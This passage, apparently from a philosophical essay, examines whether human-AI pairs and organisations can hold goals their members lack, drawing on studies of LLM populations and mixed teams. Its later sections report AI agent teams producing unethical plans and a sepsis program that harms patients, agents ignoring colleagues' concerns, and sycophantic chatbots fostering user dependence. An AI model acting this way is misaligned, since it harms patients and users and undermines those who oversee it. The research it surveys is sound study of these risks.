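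The doctor can also refuse to operate. Dietrich and List's theorem covers what the pair accepts, not whether anyone acts on it. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* holds that the treating physician is responsible for acting on an AI's output, and a surgeon who must answer for an operation has good reason to insist on being able to stop it. But if the doctor may set aside the AI's finding whenever its implications are unwelcome, the AI does not have an expert right, and the pair has only the doctor's judgments. The example therefore needs a doctor who could refuse to operate but goes ahead. This is plausible, since doctors do sometimes carry out a plan they argued against, for instance when a panel of colleagues has decided on it.

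### Whether the AI has an opinion to overrule

The original case also assumes that the AI has opinions. A program that turns scans into growth scores produces no answer to the other two questions, and some people would say that it has no beliefs, any more than a thermometer believes that a patient has a fever. If they are right, only the doctor has attitudes. The case is then like one in which a doctor thinks a laboratory test is faulty but has agreed to follow a rule that relies on it. The doctor still disagrees with the resulting plan, but few people would say that the doctor and the test, as a pair, have a goal of their own.

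If an AI rejects surgery, a functionalist would expect it not only to say "no" when asked but also to recommend drugs instead, plan later appointments on the assumption that there will be no operation, and change its recommendation if it learned that the drugs had stopped working. An AI that manages a patient's treatment over several months could meet this standard, but one that only labels images could not. Whether the doctor and the AI together count as an agent is a further question, which also arises for larger organisations.

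We can say that neither member holds a goal only if we know what each member thinks separately. This is easy for the doctor and the AI in the table because they answer the same three questions independently before anyone combines their answers. It may not be possible in closer partnerships. Rajpurkar and Topol anticipate systems that prepare cases and draft reports while learning the habits of the practice they work in. After a few years, such an AI will have adjusted its drafts to thousands of the doctor's corrections, and the doctor will be used to seeing scans already marked by the AI.

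Suppose that the two then produce a report recommending surgery, after each has revised the other's wording several times. One could ask the doctor to read the scan again without the AI, and run the AI on it without the doctor. If both recommended against surgery, the pair might have had a goal that neither member held. But it might equally be that both members perform differently when they work alone, and that the doctor fully wanted the surgery while they were writing the report.

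## An organisation staffed by people and AI agents

Many AI agents already work inside organisations. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that groups of them divide work, follow routines and produce collective results, though without human motives or trust. When they work alongside people, the whole organisation might be a single agent, with goals that could come from the people, the AI agents or neither. Much depends on whether an AI can be a member of an organisation or only part of its equipment.

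### AI agents as members

List thinks a company is already a kind of AI. For a functionalist, agency can run on biological hardware, as in people, on electronic hardware, as in robots, or on social hardware, as in companies, which process information through meetings and votes. A company whose board votes on an AI's sales forecasts runs on both electronic and social hardware.

This doesn't make the AI a member, since the company's phone system is electronic too. But an AI that keeps the factory supplied with parts, and looks for another supplier when one runs out, meets List's conditions for agency. If the company's procedures also take the AI's judgments into account when deciding what the company does, a functionalist has little reason to deny that the AI is a member.

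If a company had AI agents as members, its attitudes would supervene on those of its people and its AI agents together. As List points out, people make up a group agent, but they only design and operate an AI. An AI's attitudes can change while its designers' attitudes stay the same. Two companies with the same rules and like-minded employees could therefore want different things if their AI agents did.

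A mixed company could easily have a goal that no human in it holds, because one of its AI agents might hold it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the view that a company's intentions always originate in its members, and that the company only shapes them and carries them out. Someone who holds that view could accept this case without believing in group agents. The stronger claim, that the company has a goal that neither its people nor its AI agents hold, needs separate support.

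In some organisations the goals would probably come from the AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, without which the A-corp could take no legal action, and the manager could pass on limited permissions to other AI agents. Since an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, managers would have good reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to have coherent goals that generally match those of their AI managers. An A-corp might then be a group agent with a goal that its human owner lacks, but its managers would share that goal.

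It may also be unclear how many members a mixed organisation has. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection, and it is hard to say whether there are then eighteen agents or one. Suppose that eighteen such copies favour a plan and ten employees oppose it. Most members favour the plan if each copy counts separately, but only one in eleven does if the copies count as one. This uncertainty has less effect on the claim that no member holds a certain goal, because that claim doesn't depend on how many times we count copies that agree.

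### The Boeing of the future

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents have taken over many jobs as engineers, mechanics, managers and quality inspectors. If this Boeing sold an unsafe plane, one might try to avoid the idea of a mixed group agent by saying that the human employees form their own group agent, which is to blame.

Storrs-Fox replies that in many mixed organisations the humans would not form a group agent by themselves. He compares them to the left-handed members of a university, who have no shared goals and do nothing together except as part of the university. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed members, the left-handed ones would still not be a group agent. In that case, the mixed group may be the only group agent.

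How far this applies to Boeing depends on who reports to whom. If a human inspector reports to an AI manager, which instructs a human mechanic, the two people are connected only through the AI, much as the left-handers are connected only through their university. But if a human board still votes on the company's strategy, the board could be a group agent inside the larger one. The comparison also only rules out a rival, so it may still be that nothing larger than an individual person or AI is an agent.

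Storrs-Fox is mainly interested in blame. Most of us don't think a dog is culpable for dirtying a carpet, because it cannot understand moral matters, and he reports that many philosophers say the same of current and near-future AI. A company can understand moral matters through its human members, even if it also has AI agents. But Storrs-Fox thinks it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply this understanding to that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. On his view, if AI agents designed, inspected and approved the unsafe plane among themselves, the company would not be culpable for it, even if it had conscientious people in its marketing department.

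Whether a mixed company is culpable is a separate question from whether it has goals, since a dog can want its dinner without being culpable for anything. But Storrs-Fox's point about where humans are placed in the company also applies to beliefs. Like the bank whose employees never speak to one another, a company cannot act on what an inspector knows about a faulty part if the inspector can neither stop the plane nor tell anyone who can.

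List cares less about where a company's moral abilities come from. A referee suggested that an organisation might respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do. List answered that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds, whatever the mechanism. On his view, a company could in principle be a moral agent because of a well-designed AI that checks its decisions.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reject this possibility for robots. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that whether we are responsible for what we do depends partly on how we came to be as we are. Even if a robot had every ability that moral agency requires, they argue, it would lack the necessary autonomy because it was engineered. They also argue that a human and a robot cannot together form a morally responsible agent, and that a robot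 which isn't a moral agent cannot bear even part of the responsibility.

An argument that robots lack moral responsibility because of their history may also rule out companies, because founders design companies too. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, describe four organised groups that they consider morally responsible and that pose problems for existing historicist accounts. Hakli and Mäkelä might accept that companies are not morally responsible, since in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* they describe the standard view as denying moral agency to animals, robots and collectives.

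Even if they are right, their argument doesn't show that a mixed company has no goals. If a sect brainwashes someone into wanting to give away their savings, that person may not be responsible for doing so, but they still want to do it.

### Three criteria for a hybrid agent

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) asks more directly when people and AI form one agent. It proposes three criteria:

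- Goal alignment: the people and the AI share a unified set of goals that guides what they do.
- Functional complementarity: they contribute different abilities, and together can do things that neither could do alone.
- Stable interactivity: they go on working together reliably, adjusting to each other and recovering from errors.

A set of trading programs that exchange information but each follow their own strategy fails the first criterion. The paper contrasts this with a flood rescue in which human operators and autonomous drones must choose between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI departs from its protocol and puts the evacuation first. The paper treats this as a sign that the whole system is an agent, because the system is pursuing the rescue instead of following rules. But as described, only the AI adapts. The example would be better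 evidence if the operators changed their plans in response and the drones then adjusted to the new plans.

One objection is that criteria like these make every useful tool part of an agent. A scholar who relies on Google and Wikipedia to write an article doesn't form a joint mind with their servers. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* answers that a component belongs to the agent only if it is inseparable from how the system processes information and the system cannot do without it. A calculator only helps its user, but a radiologist and an AI are more closely integrated if the radiologist learns to recognise the AI's typical mistakes and the AI changes in response to the radiologist's feedback.

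The feedback is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but the general standard is too strict for organisations. Most companies can do without any particular employee, yet their employees are still members. Membership seems to depend on whether the company's procedures give someone's judgments a role in forming its position, even if somebody else could fill that role.

Another objection is that real cooperation requires people to understand one another through lived experience. On this view, a defendant's remorse may move a judge in a way that it cannot move an algorithm, so an AI can only be the judge's tool. The paper replies that judges also rely on inference and are prone to bias, and that even people who work closely together have separate experiences. If human groups can be agents without a shared consciousness, then mixed groups can be too, provided their members respond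 to one another reliably. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the group itself must be conscious, but not to someone who thinks each member must be, though a functionalist has no reason to require that.

### Do the members' goals have to match?

If the requirement of goal alignment means that members must share all the group's goals, then by definition a mixed group can't have a goal that its members lack. The doctor and the AI whose divided authority committed them to an operation they both opposed would not count as an agent aiming at surgery, even if they persistently worked to arrange it.

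*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* probably doesn't intend this, because it also says a hybrid system's overall goals emerge from interaction and are not located in any one component. The two claims are consistent if alignment concerns only a broad purpose. The doctor and the AI both want the patient to recover, but the pair could still acquire a more specific goal that neither has. Even this looser requirement excludes a group whose broadest purpose differs from its members' purposes. The paper also says the humans in a hybrid agent keep control over its goals. If so, a goal that all of them reject can last only until they notice it and agree on a change.

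On List's account, a group can be an agent even if its members disagree about its objectives and struggle for control over them, as long as social scientists need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define a similar idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. By their definition, a group is a collective agent if a simpler model that treats it as one rational agent correctly predicts what it will do, including what it would do if someone changed its parts or surroundings.

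Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action would bring, and the actor aims to choose actions the critic scores highly. Neither aims at the reward itself. But if different actions began to earn rewards, the critic would change its predictions and the actor would change its choices to match. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the pair can be modelled correctly as a single agent that maximises reward.

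A mixed company could work in the same way. Suppose an AI that aims only to be accurate forecasts the profit from each proposed product, and a manager who cares only about her bonus earns it by always choosing the product with the highest forecast. The company would pursue profit, although neither the AI nor the manager cares about it. An individualist will point out that somebody, perhaps the owner, set up this arrangement to make money. The example is more persuasive if the owner has since died and the heirs take no interest in the company.

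Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who had different preferences about pollution. They changed some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating the country as a single agent. When countries adopted the median vote, the predictions had 89 per cent less error than assuming that nothing would change. When countries used a more elaborate procedure designed to maximise the citizens' total benefit, the predictions had 95 per cent less error than assuming no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9 per cent worse than assuming no change.

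These results suggest that a group can behave like one agent even if its members don't share goals, but that how the group combines their views matters a great deal. Under median voting, a country's goal is roughly that of its middle citizen. Maximising everyone's total benefit is a better candidate for a goal that the members lack, since each simulated citizen cares only about their own benefit. The simulation is deliberately simple and assumes that a country's preferences have the same mathematical form as a citizen's.

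Prediction is also a weak test of agency. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that one might ascribe collective agency even to a market of buyers and sellers, or to flowers and the insects that pollinate them. List holds that successfully treating something as an agent is only evidence that it meets the conditions for agency. The profit-seeking company would meet them only if something in it, such as its planning routines, represented profit as the goal.

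### Tool, extended mind or group

Someone who doubts that a person and an AI can form a group can describe the pair more simply in two ways. The person may just be using the AI as a tool, in which case the goals are the person's own, or the AI may have become part of the person's mind.

The second idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their example of Otto, who has dementia and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is part of his mind. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says he expects personalised AI to become part of people's minds too, if its information is properly integrated with the information in their brains. New Scientist reports that he also worries this will leave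 people vulnerable if the services become unavailable.

If Clark is right, some apparent cases of a joint goal involve only one agent. Suppose a novelist's AI assistant keeps track of where the plot is heading, and the novelist relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. An ending the novelist couldn't recall without the assistant would then still be the novelist's own plan. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a further category for drawing and writing with generative AI, in which the person and the AI shape an intention together.

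Clark holds that a living organism remains at the centre of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and suggests that a machine's thinking could extend into people instead. For example, an AI that plans deliveries might have human workers read blurred addresses. The goals would then be the machine's, and the people's role would be closer to that of Otto's notebook.

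One way to tell these arrangements apart is to look at what happens when the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is a tool, the person can ignore it, as they would a faulty thermometer. If it is part of the person's mind, the disagreement is more like one person being undecided. If the two are members of a group, each can keep its own judgment, and they need a procedure to decide what the group will do.

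The extended mind is the least plausible description of a large organisation, because it is hard to say whose mind would be extended. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with distributed cognition, which studies how thinking is spread across many people and artefacts. But thinking can be spread this way without creating a new agent that has goals, as when strangers correct one another's entries in an online encyclopedia.

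All these relationships could exist in the same office. An engineer at the future Boeing might use one AI to calculate loads and rely on another to remember the reasons for past design decisions, while a third inspects the finished work and can refuse to approve it. The engineer can overrule the first and may hardly notice the second, but when the third refuses approval, the company has to decide whether to follow the engineer or the AI.

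## Experiments with human-AI pairs and groups of AI models

It is usually hard to find out what members of an organisation thought before they began to influence one another. This is easier with AI systems, because a researcher can question a model alone, clear its memory, and then put copies of it into a group.

To be evidence for a group attitude, an experiment would have to find a tendency in the group that its members lacked when tested separately. The group would also have to keep or recover that tendency when something disturbed it, and the tendency would have to guide what the group did, as a goal does, rather than merely describe where its members ended up.

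Many early experiments on people working with AI measured performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to *Can AI Make the Team?* in Communications of the ACM. This finding is now mostly of historical interest, since the AI systems are several generations old and later results are mixed. Performance is also separate from attitudes. A writer with a spellchecker makes fewer mistakes than the writer alone, but the two have no joint opinion. The doctor and the AI with divided authority could have a joint goal even if they treated patients badly.

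### A game about names

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model, which played a naming game:

1. The experimenters' software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
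3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five games, including both players' choices, and the software picks another pair.

The instructions describe a game between two players and never mention a larger group. Even so, every group came to agree on a single letter, and three of the four models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

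This is not very surprising, since the game rewards matching. But some letters won far more often than others over many runs, whereas interchangeable letters would have won about equally often. The agents might have preferred those letters from the start, so the researchers recorded what agents chose in their first game, when their memories were empty. With ten letters to choose from, two of the models showed a significant preference and two did not. With only Q and M, none of the four did in 5,000 or 10,000 trials per model, enough that a preference of even two percentage points would probably have shown up. Yet groups of all four models settled on M more often than on Q.

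The researchers traced this bias in one model, Llama 3.1, by giving single agents different records of past games.

| Games in the agent's memory | Average chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| none | 50.8% |
| one | 48.7% |
| two | 56.3% |

An agent nearly always repeats a letter that has just matched and switches after a mismatch. After two mismatches, however, it favours M. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M returns to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that played Q against M and then M against Q returns to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents therefore meet M more often as the game goes on, which makes them more likely to choose it.

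So each agent lacks a preference for M at the start but is already disposed to favour M after certain experiences. One could discover this disposition by testing a single copy with invented records, without running a group. Like the employees' decision about their pay, the bias follows from facts about the members, but those facts include more than each member's view on a single question.

To test how stable the agreement was, the researchers filled every agent's memory with one letter and added agents that always played the other. In one Llama 3 group, about one such agent in 48 was enough to overturn a weak convention. In some Llama 2 groups it took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q drifted to M even when no such agents were added.

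The agents try only to match their partners, and nothing in the group represents M as a goal. The group reaches M from different starting points, which looks a little like aiming at M, but a marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side. If something stopped M from spreading in the usual way, the group would not look for another way to spread it.

### Did the models know the game already?

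Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models were repeating what they had learned from published research. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models correctly identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. Many also predicted that the players would eventually agree.

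Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned all responded as if facing a single opponent. They argue that if agents stuck to the first letter that matched, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. They also argue that a few agents who never changed their choice could not overturn an established convention if the models were merely reciting the usual outcome.

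The criticism makes the agreement less impressive as a spontaneous invention, but it doesn't explain the bias, because knowing how coordination games work gives no reason to prefer M to Q. If training did somehow explain the bias, its source would be in the individual models, as the invented records had already shown.

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), reports that interaction can strengthen a model's own bias, override it or create a new one, and that the effect does not grow steadily with group size.

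### Opinions that a majority holds in place

A group can settle on the opposite of what its members would choose alone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 50 copies of a model one of two opposing opinions. At every step, they told one randomly chosen agent which opinions all the others held and asked which it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

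Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the answers fitted one formula. Let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. The chance that an agent chooses A is then:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model tends to follow the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time when the others are evenly divided, but only 4 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of them support B. A group that starts evenly split will therefore usually settle on A, but one that starts with a large majority for B will keep its majority for B.

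For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck like this, compared with about 30 per cent for ChatGPT. In one test, the researchers took a Gemma group of 50, added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. The group kept the opinion those agents had imposed. On another question, renewable energy against fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

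De Marzo and colleagues call this a collective memory, since the group's position depends on events that no agent remembers. The political party's position also depended on its past, but the party recorded that past in minutes. Here the only trace of the past is what the agents currently say. Two groups with different positions therefore also have members with different opinions, so the result is compatible with supervenience.

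The imposed opinion survives disturbance well, but the members hold it too, since nearly every agent in a stuck group will support B when asked. They support B because the others do, and would lean towards A if the others were evenly divided. The agents also do nothing with the opinion except state it.

Discussion can also change a model's moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), six models considered dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others. All six judged the harm more acceptable after discussion in pairs or groups of three than when they reasoned alone. Again, the most natural description is that the members influenced one another.

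### People who learn a machine's bias

Influence can also pass between people and AI. The first experiment in Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
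2. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It judged 65 per cent of new sets to be more sad.
3. Fifty new people judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer to each one and could then change their own. Beforehand they had answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time. By the last of six blocks of trials, they did so 61 per cent of the time.

The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so inconsistent. When people's answers depend only weakly on the faces, a program can predict more answers correctly by favouring the more common one. The researchers confirmed this when they trained the program on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time.

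The figures for the third stage count people's first answers, which they gave before they saw the program's judgment of that set, so they were not copying it. They had come to judge faces as sadder. A comparison group saw other people's answers instead of the program's, and its judgments did not shift significantly. People who saw the program's answers but thought they came from a person shifted less, to 55 per cent.

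Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but the experiment did not complete one. The first fifty people influenced the program, which then influenced a different fifty. Closing the loop would have required retraining the program on the second group's answers. Still, a small bias grew as it passed from people to the program and back to people.

This is mutual influence rather than a joint attitude, because the people at the end of the chain hold the shifted judgment themselves. The three employees, by contrast, still opposed the pay cut after their company had accepted it. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the shift lasts, and the participants' judgments about faces had no further use.

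Another of their experiments shows why it can be hard to find out what a member of a human-AI pair thinks. 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from an accurate program, a noisy one and one that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points. The accurate program made people more accurate and the biased one made them more biased, by similar amounts relative to where they started. But people thought the accurate program had influenced them much more. Someone who works with an AI every day may pick up an opinion from it and sincerely report that opinion as their own.

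The same problem would arise if a person and a chatbot drifted into a project that neither had started with, such as a business plan developed over months of conversation. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility or repair conflicts, and increased their trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it. Such a chatbot could easily leave the person wanting the project, in which case the person would hold the goal. Showing that only the pair held it would require a record of what the person wanted at the start and separate tests like those for the doctor and the AI. The case would be much stronger if the person disowned the plan whenever they were alone, a fresh copy of the chatbot showed no interest in it, and the two still resumed it each time they talked.

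### Mixed groups describe a shape

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in the same groups and varied the proportions. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape in writing. Each partner then saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured agreement by how similar in meaning the group's final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

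| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | AI agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | people |
| 50% | 0.59 | people |
| 75% | 0.73 | people |

A few AI agents helped people to agree, a larger number made agreement harder, and a large majority restored agreement, but on a different kind of description. In the groups with few AI agents, about 80 per cent of the final descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. In the groups that were three-quarters AI, only 5 per cent did, and the rest mostly listed triangles and squares. The AI agents had an advantage because they were copies of one model, so they described the shape in similar ways from the first round. They also changed their descriptions less than people did.

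When agreement was strong, then, it mostly followed one side's way of describing the shape. This is some evidence against the idea that mixed groups readily form a view new to both sides. The small increase in agreement from a few AI agents is a property of the group, since agreement requires more than one individual, but it isn't an attitude the group holds.

Mixed pairs seem to have even more trouble. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), two people or two AI systems could develop a shared shorthand, but a person and an AI could not. Mixed pairs were also less accurate than pairs of people, even after the researchers prompted the AI to write messages about as long as a person's. Distrust of machines probably doesn't fully explain this, because people could not reliably tell that their partner was an AI. A mixed pair is half AI, which is within the range where Chen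 and colleagues' groups struggled to agree.

### Teams that act

Teams of AI agents that write software or business plans come closer to the organisations List and Pettit have in mind, because they divide up work and produce something together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with a single copy of the same model. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They designed 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. In one task, the business goal is to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans.

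Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. Single agents refused the task more often, which explained part of the difference, but about 78 per cent of it remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

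The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split up the work, and an agent asked only to make financial projections did not consider whether the plan was ethical. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and eventually stopped emailing them.

In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager and eight coders build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The program therefore shows how its makers traded lives against money. A second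 task set up a similar conflict between attracting readers to news articles and avoiding misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points the teams' average safety score was below a single agent's, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
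| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Shen and colleagues found that with Claude Opus 4.5 the gap nearly vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task. The two OpenAI models they tested mostly showed no gap.

It is unclear whether the members of these teams lacked the team's tendency. A single copy that handles the whole task is more cautious, but it is a different arrangement of the same model, so its caution doesn't show what the team's own members thought of the finished product. A coder who would have objected to the sepsis program may never have run it. Some agents did notice that it missed patients, but they explained the problem away or left it to someone else. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that no study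 of this kind establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned with ethical standards before they interacted. A team could therefore be magnifying a weakness that every copy already had.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, the average gap across the five models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

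Reviewers did not reliably remove the teams' tendency, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most effective remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With both changes, most teams became about as cautious as a single agent.

This is a good reason to doubt that the teams had a goal of saving money at patients' expense. A team with that goal would have worked around the new safety lead, perhaps by cutting costs in a part of the program the lead had not checked, but these teams became safer. The reviewers' failure is not evidence of such a goal either. A team can keep missing patients because nobody checks the whole program, without anyone or anything working to keep costs down.

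A more direct test would use Jørgensen and colleagues' predictive definition of a collective agent. Researchers could raise or lower the price of treatment and see whether a single way of weighing lives against money predicted every program the team then built. If it did, and if each agent rejected that weighing when asked about the finished program, there would be much stronger evidence that the team has a goal its members lack.
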